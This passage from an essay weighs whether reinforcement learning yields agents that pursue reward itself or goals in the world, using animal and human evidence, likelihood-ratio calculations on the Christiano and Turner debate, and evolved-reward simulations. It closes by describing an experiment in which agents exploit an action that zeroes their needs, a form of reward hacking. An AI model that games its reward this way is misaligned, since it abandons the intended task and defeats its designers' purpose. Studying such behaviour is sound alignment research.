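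We also don't know that the rats enjoyed it. Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the evidence in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* and concluded that dopamine isn't responsible for the pleasure of rewards or for learning about them. They think dopamine makes things attractive, so that an animal "wants" them whether or not it likes them. If so, an animal might work hard for a burst of dopamine without enjoying it, and pleasure and the learning signal would be less closely linked than the calculations in this discussion assume.

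### The rats and the salty lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, later showed how quickly an animal's wants can change. They taught rats to expect a taste as salty as the Dead Sea whenever a metal lever appeared. The rats hated the taste and learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then depleted the sodium in the rats' bodies and presented the lever again. The rats immediately jumped on it and gnawed it, although salt that strong had always disgusted them.

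The rats couldn't have learned from experience that salt relieves a lack of sodium because, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out, laboratory animals almost never run short of it. In the simplest form of RL, a cue's value is a running summary of the reward that has followed it, so the lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats had tasted salt while short of sodium and liked it.

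The reward from salt changes with the body's needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that a salty drink normally lowers the activity of rats' dopamine neurons. After sodium depletion, the same drink caused larger peaks than sugar had earlier. But those rats were tasting the salt, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats changed their behaviour before tasting it. Their brains must have combined what they had learned about the lever with an inborn response to sodium depletion, which natural selection would obviously favour.

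This counts against the view that RL alone explains what animals want. It is also a slightly odd example of an external goal. The rats gnawed a piece of metal that contained no salt, so at least part of their desire was directed at the cue rather than the salt they needed.

### Whether people want more than experience

People, unlike rats, can tell us whether they would care about something they will never experience. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, believing they were real. He thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them.

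Most people do refuse Nozick's machine, as the philosopher Dan Weijers found in a survey published in 2014, but their reasons are less clear. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave. Only about half wanted to leave when he told them nothing about their real lives, and a large majority chose to stay when he told them that they were really in prison. If contact with reality were all that mattered to them, nearly everyone should have left. Some of the people who refuse Nozick's machine may refuse because they prefer the life they already have.

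People's answers also depend on how the experience is delivered. Hindriks and Douven reported in 2018 that roughly three in ten people would use the machine, but about half would take a pill with a similar effect. A tank full of electrodes is frightening for reasons unrelated to whether experience is all that matters.

All of these studies ask about imaginary choices, and people may not act as they say they would. Many respondents probably also don't accept the scenario as described. They may worry that the machine will break down, or think of family members who would miss them. Concern for family is itself an external goal if it persists when they imagine being unable to feel guilt. If a desire for pleasure counts as caring about reward, the surveys suggest that many people put something else above reward and that a sizeable minority might not.

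### What the brain's reward function might be

So far we have only needed to say that food is rewarding. Saying exactly what the brain rewards is much harder, and *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) explains why. When a program learns to play a video game, a programmer has decided what earns points, and the program receives its score through a separate input. An animal has no programmer and no obvious separate input. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace reach it through its ordinary senses, and its brain has to work out what they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

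Evolution could have supplied fixed rules for basic needs, and dopamine neurons do receive signals about hunger and fatigue from the hypothalamus. But a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. It is hard to see how an inborn rule could take moral convictions into account.

They propose that the brain stores a desired level, or setpoint, for each of several needs, and that reward is progress towards those levels. Suppose a monkey is short of 4 units of water and 3 units of food. If these shortages are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, the monkey's distance from its setpoints is the longest side, √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of water reduces the distance to 4.24, a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to 4.47, a reward of 0.53. If the monkey were just as hungry but not thirsty, it would start at a distance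 of 3, and a unit of water would increase this to 3.16, so the same drink would be slightly punishing.

Juechems and Summerfield think people acquire setpoints for money, status, health and moral worth in addition to the inborn ones. A student who decides to become a lawyer would then find it rewarding to get closer to law school. They accept that setpoints can't explain all behavior, because animals go on eating after food has gone straight into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value.

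If people's goals determine what they find rewarding, R and X become harder to tell apart. A parent would find their child's safety rewarding because they want the child to be safe. Humans would then be bound to have goals of this kind, and E would be nearly certain whatever other RL agents are like. But this leaves the origin of the goals unexplained. De Font-Reaulx objects that acquiring a new goal looks like a kind of learning, and that learning already needs something to aim at.

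He finds the obvious alternative, which he calls nativism, no better. On this view, reward consists of inborn signals that food, sex and injury set off. It fits the learning algorithms well, but it implies that people pursue science and love only to get more of those signals. It also implies that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them, as Olds and Milner's rats did. But people tend to regard such behaviour as a disorder, and some manage to resist it.

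De Font-Reaulx suggests that both views are mistaken in giving one quantity two roles. In standard RL, the agent learns from reward and also tries to maximize it. He proposes that animals only learn from it. A reward signal is evidence about how valuable something is, just as the light reaching your eye is evidence about how far away an object is. You use the light to judge the distance, but your judgement is about the object. Other evidence can also change your judgement of something's value. If you want a doughnut and then read that it has 600 calories, you may immediately want it less, without eating anything. An artificially produced reward would be misleading evidence, and someone who understood where it came from could disregard it.

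This would explain why a person might turn down the experience machine while a rat keeps pressing the lever. The comparison with perception may also explain why understanding isn't always enough. Many optical illusions look the same after you have learned how they work, and people who know exactly what a drug does to their brain can still crave it. De Font-Reaulx presented this philosophical proposal at a symposium in May 2026, and it doesn't include an experiment that would distinguish it from its rivals.

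It doesn't fit neatly under X either. De Font-Reaulx holds that every motive aims at a single quantity, which he calls basic value, and that nothing else is valuable to us purely for its own sake. On this view, a parent's concern for a child would reflect an estimate of basic value formed partly by the parent's experiences. Such parents' choices would still count in favour of X, because the parents would give up reward they knew to be misleading in order to protect the child.

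### How much of the observation is secure

The claim that humans learn partly by reinforcement is about as well established as anything in psychology. There is also good evidence that bursts of dopamine can drive this learning, though the direct causal tests come mostly from rodents. It is an open question whether those bursts carry the prediction error used in the standard algorithms. E depends only on the broad claim that humans learn partly by reinforcement, so the dispute over dopamine hardly affects it.

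It is also close to certain that humans have some external goals. Everyday conduct is better evidence for this than the experiments, because devaluation can't show that a goal is external and the surveys rely on imaginary machines. People pay for life insurance for decades so that their families will have money after they die. They probably aren't just buying peace of mind, since few of them would accept a worthless policy together with a pill that made them believe in it.

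The finer description is much less certain. Both humans and rats seem to belong in the mixed group, with goals in the world and some attraction to reward or something close to it. Which prevails depends on how directly the reward is available. Rats that could stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever neglected food, while most people turn down a hypothetical offer of lifelong pleasure. Very few humans have faced the rats' choice, and the effects of addictive drugs, the nearest common equivalent, vary greatly from person to person. It is reasonable to describe most people in ordinary circumstances as mixed, with external goals prevailing, but this is a judgement that no one has checked by measurement.

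## Calculating the likelihood ratio and judging its size

How strongly E supports X depends on two probabilities, P(E|X) and P(E|R). Christiano and Turner gave figures for the coarse version of E, that humans care about things in the real world, so the calculations use that version. Their figures are guesses, but we can work out what each implies.

### The law of likelihood

The likelihood ratio turns prior odds into posterior odds, but some philosophers and statisticians also treat it as the measure of evidence itself, whatever the prior odds are. Mayo (2018), in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, credits this idea to Ian Hacking, who called it the law of likelihood in 1965. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states the law, evidence supports one of two incompatible hypotheses over the other if and only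 if the evidence is more probable under that hypothesis. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is.

Richard Royall, who did most to promote the law of likelihood, generally applied it only to simple hypotheses, so his version doesn't cover R and X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a general version, which allows probabilities that differ from person to person. We have to use that version for E, so the ratio is only as objective as the opinions about brains and evolution it is based on.

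Suppose P(E|X) and P(E|R) are both at least p. Neither can be more than 1, so the ratio P(E|X) / P(E|R) is largest when P(E|X) is 1 and P(E|R) is p, which gives 1/p. It is smallest when those values are swapped, which gives p.

| Both probabilities are at least | The ratio lies between | Highest probability of X, starting from even odds | Most bits in favour of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 and 1.25 | 55.6% | 0.32 |
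| 0.95 | 0.95 and 1.053 | 51.3% | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 and 1.010 | 50.3% | 0.01 |

The last column gives the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, in bits, so a ratio of 2 is one bit, 4 is two bits and 8 is three. Bits are convenient because we can add them when observations are independent under each hypothesis, instead of multiplying the ratios.

Each end of the range depends on only one of the two assumptions. The ratio can't exceed 1/p if P(E|R) is at least p, and it can't fall below p if P(E|X) is at least p.

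An observation that is highly probable under both hypotheses is weak evidence only because the ratio of the two probabilities has to be close to 1. When both probabilities are low, the ratio can be close to 1 or far from it. For example, if a certain rash appears in 0.2% of people who have the disease that affects 1% of the town, and in 0.01% of people who don't, the likelihood ratio is 0.002 / 0.0001, or 20. The rash is then better evidence of the disease than the positive test, which had a ratio of 10, even though almost nobody with the disease gets the rash. A doctor who ignored the rash because it is rare among patients with the disease would be making a serious mistake.

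### Christiano's 1.25 and Turner's 0.2

Christiano's figure of 1.25 comes from the first row of the table, but he attached the 80% to the wrong hypothesis. He asked readers to suppose that humans had an 80% chance of caring about the real world if RL agents *don't* usually care about reward, so P(E|X) is 0.8. His fraction was P(E|R) / P(E|X), which can't be more than 1.25 when the denominator is 0.8. Because a large value of this fraction favours R, his example limits how far E could move someone towards R, but Turner was claiming that E moves us towards X.

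As written, the example is compatible with Turner's position. If P(E|X) is 0.8 and P(E|R) is Turner's 0.2, E favours X by a factor of 4. Christiano's limit follows if P(E|R) is 0.8, because P(E|X) / 0.8 can't be more than 1.25. He very likely meant this, since he had just said he thought P(E|R) was fairly high. With that correction, his arithmetic is right. Someone who starts at even odds ends up at 1.25 to 1 at most, which makes X 56% likely, and Christiano thought the real update was smaller than that.

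Turner guessed that P(E|R) is about 0.2, which limits the ratio to at most about 5. A ratio of 5 would take the same person from even odds to 83%. He explained that, given R, E would surprise him slightly more than one specific result of two coin flips, which has a probability of 0.25. Using 0.25 instead of 0.2 would lower the maximum ratio to 4 and the resulting probability to 80%.

Turner gave this estimate before Hebbar asked him about parents who sacrifice themselves for their children. Afterwards he suggested an update of perhaps one bit against his view that selection doesn't particularly favour people who care about reality. One bit doubles the odds that selection does favour them, but it doesn't double P(E|R). Suppose, for illustration, that P(E|R) is 0.5 if selection favours such people and 0.1 if it doesn't. Turner's 0.2 then corresponds to odds of 1 to 3 that it does. Doubling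 these odds gives 2 to 3, or 40%, and P(E|R) rises to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, which is 0.26. The highest possible ratio falls from 5 to about 3.8, which would still leave Turner much closer to his original position than to Christiano's.

Neither of them gave a definite value for P(E|X), apart from Christiano's misplaced 80%. Fortunately it makes little difference, provided it is high:

| | P(E\|X) = 0.80 | P(E\|X) = 0.90 | P(E\|X) = 0.99 |
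|---|---|---|---|
| P(E\|R) = 0.20 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 4.95 |
| P(E\|R) = 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| P(E\|R) = 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.24 |
| P(E\|R) = 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

The ratio changes by about a quarter across any row, but it falls to a quarter of its original value down any column as P(E|R) rises from 0.20 to 0.80. Disagreement about the strength of the evidence therefore comes almost entirely from disagreement about P(E|R).

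If you can't decide between Turner and Christiano, you have to average the probabilities of E under R before dividing. Suppose you think P(E|R) is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Your overall probability of E under R is then 0.5, and the ratio can be at most 2. Averaging the two limits, 5 and 1.25, would wrongly give about 3.1. The correct limit is closer to Christiano's because the version of R that makes E likely contributes most of the probability that R gives to E.

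### If humans had cared only about reward

If P(E|X) = 0.99 and P(E|R) = 0.8, seeing E multiplies the odds on X by 0.99 / 0.8, or about 1.24. If humans had turned out to care about nothing in the world except as a way to get reward, that would have favoured R by 20 to 1, because its probability is 0.01 under X and 0.2 under R. Someone who started at 50% on X would rise to 55% after seeing E, but would have fallen to less than 5% if E had been false.

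The test was fair to X, even though it could raise X's probability only a little and lower it a lot, because the large fall was much less likely than the small rise. Before learning anything about humans, a person at even odds should have given E a probability of 0.895, the average of 0.99 and 0.8. Their probability for X would have had an 89.5% chance of rising by 5.3 percentage points and a 10.5% chance of falling by 45.2 points. Each change multiplied by its chance is about 4.75 points, so the rise and fall cancel and the expected change is zero.

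The same is true of any observation, because

P(X) = P(E) × P(X|E) + P(not E) × P(X|not E)

The left side is the probability of X now, and the right side is the average of what it might become. Bayesians call this conservation of expected evidence. If you expect that an observation will probably raise your confidence in X, there must also be a chance that it will lower it, and the more certain you are of the rise, the smaller the rise must be compared with the possible fall. If you are certain that you will see E, seeing it can't change your confidence in X.

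*A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979) reports a closely related observation from Alan Turing's codebreaking work, that the expected ratio against a true hypothesis is exactly 1. In the example, if R is true, there is an 80% chance of a ratio of about 1.24 against it and a 20% chance of a ratio of 0.05, so the average is 0.99 + 0.01, or 1.

In bits, however, we should expect an average of 0.62 in favour of R if R is true, but only 0.26 in favour of X if X is true. A theorem by Good, in *List of Properties*, covers all experiments with two possible outcomes. When the two hypotheses' probabilities for the same outcome add up to more than 1, as 0.99 and 0.8 do, the expected evidence is greater if the hypothesis that makes this outcome less likely is true. Finding out what humans care about was thus a reasonable test of X, and could have produced strong evidence against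 it. X passed, but it was likely to pass whichever hypothesis was true.

We can also check a guess for P(E|R) by considering the probability it gives to the absence of E. Turner's 0.2 implies that, if R is true, there was an 80% chance that humans would care about nothing in the world for its own sake. If that seems too high, P(E|R) should be more than 0.2. Christiano's 0.8 puts the same chance at 20%, and a reader who finds that too low should choose a smaller P(E|R) than his.

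### Putting a name to the size

Several statisticians have proposed verbal labels for likelihood ratios and for Bayes factors, which use averaged likelihoods to compare composite hypotheses. The best-known scale is Harold Jeffreys's. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) gives a simplified form of it, in which ratios up to 3.2 are "not worth more than a bare mention", those from 3.2 to 10 are substantial, those from 10 to 100 are strong and those above 100 are decisive. The paper also proposes its own slightly stricter scale, in which ratios up to 3 get the lowest grade, those from 3 to 20 are positive evidence, those from 20 to 150 are strong and those above 150 are very strong.

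Lee and Wagenmakers changed the labels in 2014 because they thought "substantial" sounded too decisive. According to Statlect's *Jeffreys scale*, they call a ratio from 1 to 3 anecdotal and one from 3 to 10 moderate.

Royall treated a likelihood ratio of 8 as fairly strong evidence and 32 as strong evidence, and he explained these benchmarks with an urn. Suppose an urn contains either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black ones. You draw a ball, look at it, put it back and draw again. Each white ball is twice as probable if the urn holds only white balls, so three in a row give a ratio of 8 and five in a row give 32. After three white balls, most people would suspect that the urn holds only white ones, and after five they would be fairly confident of it.

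| Scale | A ratio of 1.25 | A ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, simplified by Kass and Raftery | Not worth more than a bare mention | Substantial |
| Kass and Raftery | Not worth more than a bare mention | Positive |
| Lee and Wagenmakers | Anecdotal | Moderate |
| Royall | About a third of one white ball | Between two and three white balls |

Christiano's limit is at the bottom of every scale, so his phrase "incredibly weak" is only a mild exaggeration. Turner's limit has a respectable label on three of the scales but doesn't reach Royall's lower benchmark. The undecided reader's limit of 2 is in the lowest grade. E rises above that grade on Kass and Raftery's scale only if P(E|R) is less than one third, and it reaches Royall's 8 only if P(E|R) is less than one eighth.

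An older unit also suits the smaller number. Turing measured evidence in bans, using base-10 logarithms, and named the unit after Banbury, where the codebreakers' recording sheets were printed. A tenth of a ban, or deciban, is a ratio of about 1.26, so Christiano's 1.25 is almost exactly one deciban and Turner's 5 is about seven. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, writes that a deciban or half a deciban is about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive. Cultural Cognition Project's *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!* points out that this is an empirical claim and that it rested on the codebreakers' experience rather than on a study. If the claim is roughly right, the update Christiano argued E deserves is about the smallest that people can notice.

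The labels shouldn't carry too much weight. Kass and Raftery describe their categories as a rough description of scientific standards of evidence, and they mention a proposal that forensic evidence should reach odds of 1,000 to 1 before a court can convict someone on it alone. Statisticians also usually calculate their ratios from explicit models and measured data, whereas a ratio of 5 for E comes from a guess that P(E|R) is 0.2. If the right number could as easily be 0.1 or 0.3, the limit on the ratio is anywhere from 3.3 to 10. That range covers almost all of Jeffreys's "substantial" grade and includes values both above and below Royall's 8.

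When evidence is weak, its direction may also be uncertain. Suppose you estimate P(E|X) at 0.90 and P(E|R) at 0.85, giving a ratio of 1.06 in favour of X. If your second estimate is too low by 0.1, the ratio is really 0.95 and E favours R. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a few percentage points, so a person who thinks both are high should hesitate to say which hypothesis E favours or how strongly.

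### Whether weak evidence is evidence

On the usual Bayesian definition, E is evidence for X if it raises the probability of X at all. When R and X are the only candidates, any ratio greater than 1 is enough. The philosopher Peter Achinstein thinks this definition is far too weak. Buying one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets raises your probability of winning from zero to one in a million, so on this definition your purchase is evidence that you will win. He objects that scientists look for evidence because it gives them a good reason to believe something, and a ticket gives nobody a good reason to believe they will win.

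*Evidence and counterexample to positive relevance*, a forum post about his work, describes the alternative he considers, that E is evidence for X only if the probability of X given E exceeds some threshold. A natural threshold is one half, which means that X must be more likely than not given E.

Under the threshold, whether E counts as evidence for X depends on how probable a person thought X was beforehand. With a ratio of 1.25, the probability of X ends up above one half only if it started above 44%. With a ratio of 5, it only has to start above 17%. A person who was already confident of X for other reasons could accept Christiano's ratio and call E evidence for X, while a firm sceptic could accept Turner's ratio and deny it. They would be disagreeing about X, and the word "evidence" would hide that the confident person thinks E supports X less strongly than the sceptic does.

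A high final probability also can't be enough to make an observation evidence for a hypothesis. In the medical example, a person who tested positive still had a 91% chance of being healthy, because the disease was rare. If a probability above one half were enough, the positive test would be evidence of good health. Royall said that nobody should ever interpret a positive test this way. Achinstein avoids the problem by making high probability necessary but not sufficient, so he can say that the test is evidence of neither health nor disease. But then he has no word for the test's effect, which was to multiply the odds of disease by 10.

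It is simpler to call E evidence whenever the ratio differs from 1, and to state the ratio. Turner and Christiano used the word this way, and Christiano said he objected only to the amount of evidence, not to calling E evidence. But Achinstein is right that the word tends to suggest more. Many listeners who hear that human goals are "evidence that RL produces external goals" will think they now have a good reason to believe it, but a ratio of 1.25 gives them almost no additional reason.

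### Objections to using the ratio as a measure

Royall himself described an awkward consequence of the law of likelihood. You shuffle a deck of cards that looks ordinary and turn over the ace of diamonds. The probability of this card is 1/52 if the deck is ordinary and 1 if it is a trick deck made up entirely of aces of diamonds, so the card favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. Any other card would have favoured a deck made up entirely of that card just as strongly. Royall accepted this result. He distinguished evidence from belief and held that the card is strong evidence for the trick deck, but not strong enough to overcome our initial confidence that the deck is ordinary.

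*Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, calls this answer hopeless. People often invent a hypothesis to fit the data, like the Texan who shoots at a barn, paints a target around the holes and calls himself a marksman. Mayo wants a theory of evidence that lets us detect such tricks. Royall relies on people's prior beliefs to correct for them, but the people most likely to fool themselves are the ones whose beliefs are already biased. Mayo would also give a hypothesis less credit if someone constructed it after seeing the data than if they stated it in advance, yet the likelihood ratio is the same in both cases. She thinks we should judge evidence by how likely the test was to reveal a mistake if there was one.

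The card example is less troubling if we ask whether the deck is a trick deck of any kind. Suppose there are 52 kinds, one for each card, and all are equally likely. The probability of turning over the ace of diamonds from a trick deck is then 1/52, the same as from a normal one, so the ratio is 1. Seeing the ace rules out 51 kinds of trick deck but makes the remaining kind 52 times more probable relative to a normal deck, and these effects cancel out. A Bayesian can give this reply, but Royall couldn't, because it depends on an opinion about how common each kind is. The same reply deals with the version of R in which humans are a reliable exception to the rule. Whoever proposes that version has to say what share of R's probability it had before anyone looked at humans.

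Two commenters on Mayo's post offered other defences. Michael Lew argued that the law applies only to hypotheses within a single statistical model, which would rule out comparing the normal deck with one designed to make the observed card certain. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger asked what would stop anyone from enlarging the model to include both. He thought that a measure of evidence based on likelihoods alone can't also tell us what to believe, and that one solution is to add prior probabilities.

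Bayesians can also answer Mayo's complaint about selective reporting by including the selection in the observation. Suppose a researcher studies ten species and tells you about only one, which has external goals. For each species, let the probability of that result be 0.5 under X and 0.2 under R, independently of the others. The likelihood ratio for that species alone is 2.5. But if the researcher was always going to report a favourable species, you have learned only that at least one of the ten was favourable. The probability of that is 0.999 under X and 0.893 under R, so the ratio is about 1.12. Mayo is still right that you need to know about the other nine species to make this correction, and the ratio for the reported species can't show you that they exist.

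For E itself, Mayo's approach and the likelihood ratio both depend on how often X would have passed the test if it were false. If R is the alternative, that is P(E|R). On Christiano's figure, X would have passed 80% of the time even if R were true, so passing does little to support X. On Turner's figure, it would have passed only 20% of the time.

Turing's result that the average ratio against a true hypothesis is 1 gives a more general guarantee. A ratio of 8 or more against a true hypothesis can occur at most one time in eight, since otherwise the average would be above 1. Large ratios are therefore rarely misleading, at least when people fix both hypotheses in advance. Small ratios can mislead much more often, since a ratio of 1.25 in favour of the wrong hypothesis can occur up to 80% of the time.

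Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, makes a different objection, which she traces to Hacking. In 1972, seven years after proposing the law, Hacking wrote that he knew of no compelling argument that the same ratio "means the same" in two unrelated applications. If one experiment gives a ratio of 2 and another gives 20, we know which hypothesis each result supports, but we may not be justified in saying how much stronger the second result is. Vieland compares the ratio to the volume of mercury in a thermometer. The volume rises with temperature, but we can't read the temperature from it without also accounting for the pressure.

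Vieland thinks the focus on simple hypotheses has hidden this problem. Suppose a coin lands heads twice in ten tosses, and we want to know whether it is fair or biased towards tails. A coin with a 20% chance of heads beats a fair coin by a ratio of 6.9, and a coin with a 10% chance beats it by 4.4. "Biased towards tails" covers every chance of heads below 50%, so it has a curve of ratios. The highest point of the curve is an unsatisfactory measure because the best-fitting biased coin can never do worse than the fair one, even when exactly half the tosses are heads. Vieland suggests dividing the highest point by the area under the curve, which gives about 3.4 for these ten tosses. In her coin example, this measure behaves as she thinks evidence should. It can grow in favour of a fair coin, and each additional toss adds less than the one before. She doesn't claim to have shown that it is correct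 or that it would work in more complicated cases.

A Bayesian would average the curve instead. If every chance of heads below 50% is equally likely for a biased coin, the ratio is about 4. A ratio of 4 also means the same thing for coins as for brains, since it turns even odds into odds of 4 to 1 in both cases. This is consistent with Vieland's observation that the hundredth tail in a row hardly affects us. If the alternative to a fair coin is one that always lands tails, every tail doubles the odds in favor of the alternative. Starting from even odds, the first tail raises its probability from 50% to 67%, but the hundredth barely changes the probability because it is already very close to 100%. This reply won't satisfy Vieland, who wants to measure evidence without bringing belief into it.

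Her objection is a reason to distrust the verbal scales, which rely on a 5 in one field being comparable to a 5 in another. It is a much weaker objection to comparing Turner's figure with Christiano's, because both concern the same two hypotheses and the same observation. Even if nobody can say what a ratio of 5 means in general, Turner's limit would multiply the odds by four times as much as Christiano's.

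## Estimating how far natural selection explains the observation

Tiredness may be a sign of illness in someone who normally sleeps well, but it is very weak evidence of illness in the parent of a newborn, who would be tired even if healthy. The baby is a second cause, meaning one that would have produced the observation even if the hypothesis in question were false. Christiano thinks natural selection is a second cause of human goals. If he is right, E is likely under R as well as under X.

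Turner accepted that any mechanisms evolution added to produce such caring would weaken the evidence. How much they would weaken it depends on how likely evolution was to add them.

### The arithmetic of a second cause

Let a be the chance that RL alone would have given humans external goals, and let s be the chance that natural selection would have secured those goals if RL alone had not. Humans end up without external goals only if both fail, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − s). For either hypothesis H, therefore,

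P(E|H) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − s)

The value of a depends on the hypothesis. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.9 if X is true and 0.2 if R is true. If s is 0.5, the chance that both causes fail is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 under X and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 under R. The probability of E is then 0.95 under X and 0.6 under R, and the likelihood ratio is 1.58. Other values of s give these results:

| s | Probability of E under X | Probability of E under R | Likelihood ratio | Probability of X, starting from even odds |
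|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 4.50 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.400 | 2.31 | 70% |
| 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.600 | 1.58 | 61% |
| 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.800 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.920 | 1.08 | 52% |

P(E|R) is 0.2 in the first row, which is Turner's estimate, and 0.8 in the fourth, which gives Christiano's limit of 1.25. Two people could agree completely about what RL does on its own and still reach these very different ratios, because one thinks selection would have made no difference and the other thinks it would probably have produced the observed result if RL alone had not. Turner and Christiano may not differ in exactly this way, because Turner's 0.2 already included whatever he thought selection contributed, and Christiano never said what he expected from RL alone.

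The ratio falls fastest while the chance that selection would have secured external goals is still low. A one-in-four chance cuts the ratio almost in half.

We can also put an upper limit on the ratio without choosing a value for a. P(E|R) is at least s, so the ratio can't be more than 1/s. Someone who thinks s is 0.8 gets a limit of 1.25 without needing an opinion about RL. Anyone who thinks E favours X by more than 2 to 1 has to believe that s is below one half.

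A second cause doesn't weaken the evidence from the opposite observation. If humans had cared only about reward, both causes would have failed, and the ratio would have been 0.1 × (1 − s) divided by 0.8 × (1 − s). The factor for selection cancels, leaving 8 to 1 in favour of R whether s is 0.1 or 0.9.

The table uses the same s for both hypotheses, which may be wrong, but the value under X hardly matters because RL alone would usually produce external goals there. If s is 0.5 under R, changing it from 0 to 1 under X only raises the ratio from 1.5 to 1.67. The value under R matters much more. It is the chance that selection would have produced humans with external goals in a world where RL alone usually produces agents that want reward.

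### Whether a reward-seeker would be less fit

Christiano argued that this chance is high because natural selection favoured external goals, and evolution can select for particular kinds of RL and add plenty of other machinery. It has added some, including the inborn response that drew the sodium-starved rats to the salty lever.

But selection acts on what animals do, and they can do the right thing for many reasons. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, describes a giant sea slug that eats almost any animal matter it meets, including the eggs of other sea slugs. It doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them, because it then releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. The hormone protects the eggs without the slug needing any goal about them.

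Turner made a similar point about people. He imagined someone in an ancestral environment who cares only about rewarding feelings, such as those from eating bread, having sex, gaining power in the tribe or watching the birth of a son. This person doesn't care about the son's welfare for its own sake, but has learned habits that keep him safe and well fed because they usually lead to reward. Turner asked how this person would be less fit than someone who cared about the son himself. If looking after the son is the best way to get the reward, both people will do it.

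He then looked for situations in which they would behave differently. Other people may be able to tell when somebody doesn't care about them and only wants to use them. A person who lost friends and allies for this reason would presumably leave fewer descendants. Turner replied that someone who finds it rewarding to spend time with friends and see them succeed has good reason to help them succeed. The friends would have nothing to fear from that person, so they would gain nothing by detecting the motive.

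This reply works as long as the friendship stays rewarding. It works less well when a friend has a long illness and is miserable company, which is when people most need to know who will stand by them. A reward-seeker might stay out of habit or to avoid guilt, but a person choosing an ally would prefer one who didn't depend on either. So selection probably favoured people who cared about their friends, though nobody knows how strongly.

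Turner also considered that a reward-seeker may find a way to get the reward without doing anything useful. His example was masturbation. A person satisfied with it alone would have no children, so evolution would have had to prevent this somehow. Yet Turner observed that many people enjoy masturbation, although our ancestors could do it too and it looks like an obvious thing for selection to remove. He took this as a sign that selection doesn't correct reward-seeking very thoroughly. A simpler explanation is that people who masturbate also have sex, so the habit barely reduces how many children they have, and selection against it would have been weak. If so, we can learn little from its survival about what happens to shortcuts that greatly reduce reproduction.

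### Simulations in which rewards evolve

Natural selection could make a population of reward-seekers fitter by giving them external goals, or by leaving their motives alone and changing what they find rewarding. Researchers have simulated the second method many times. It is possible because an animal's motivation ultimately comes from evolution, whereas an engineer supplies an artificial system's reward function (the rule that determines which events bring reward), as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) explains.

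Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur if natural selection were the only feedback. They put artificial organisms in a simulated world and found that populations that both learned and evolved were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one. The organisms inherited their rewards, with occasional mutations, according to *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021). Organisms whose rewards favored harmful behavior presumably learned it and died out.

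In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) explain that an animal can't observe how its actions affect its number of descendants, so to learn, it needs an inborn way of evaluating those actions. Pain is an example, since many things that damage an animal also hurt. They argue that this system has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

The best reward function may also reward things that don't increase fitness directly. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto defined the best reward function as the one that gives agents the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. They exhaustively searched a set of candidates and found that the best one could differ from fitness itself. One of their tasks involved hunger and thirst. In such a task, if animals can't eat while thirsty and only eating counts towards fitness, one that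 finds drinking rewarding may learn to eat sooner than one that gets no reward until its first meal. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the best rewards in this task reflected both regularities shared by the environments and details of how the agent interacted with them.

These simulations support Christiano's claim that evolution can be selective about RL, but they give little support to a high s. None of them tested whether the agents wanted food or the reward from food, and the agents' fitness didn't depend on which one they wanted. If anything, the simulations support Turner's position, because the better selection is at matching rewards to fitness, the better a pure reward-seeker will do, and the less there is to gain from replacing it with an animal that cares about the world.

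The matching is never perfect, though. In another simulation, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), rewards stopped evolving when food was too plentiful, and the rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. Selection can only shape what affects survival. If caring about a child and caring about the feeling of having a healthy child lead to the same actions on nearly every day of a parent's life, selection can favor one over the other only through the few days when the actions differ.

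A recent experiment shows what can go wrong on an unusual day. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used a search algorithm to find reward functions for agents in small grid worlds, where an agent might have to fetch a key and open a door. Each candidate function gave the agent four needs, such as seeing new views and picking things up, and rewarded it for reducing those needs as well as for completing the task. The algorithm favoured candidates that helped agents learn.

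With the reward function that Metoyer selected, agents averaged a success rate of 0.83 over training on one of the tasks used in the search. Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with the same reward function and one extra action, which set all four needs to zero without a penalty. The average fell to 0.14, lower than that of agents with no needs at all. Taking the extra action at the start of an episode earned as much reward as the needs could provide in the whole episode, so little reward was left to encourage useful exploration.

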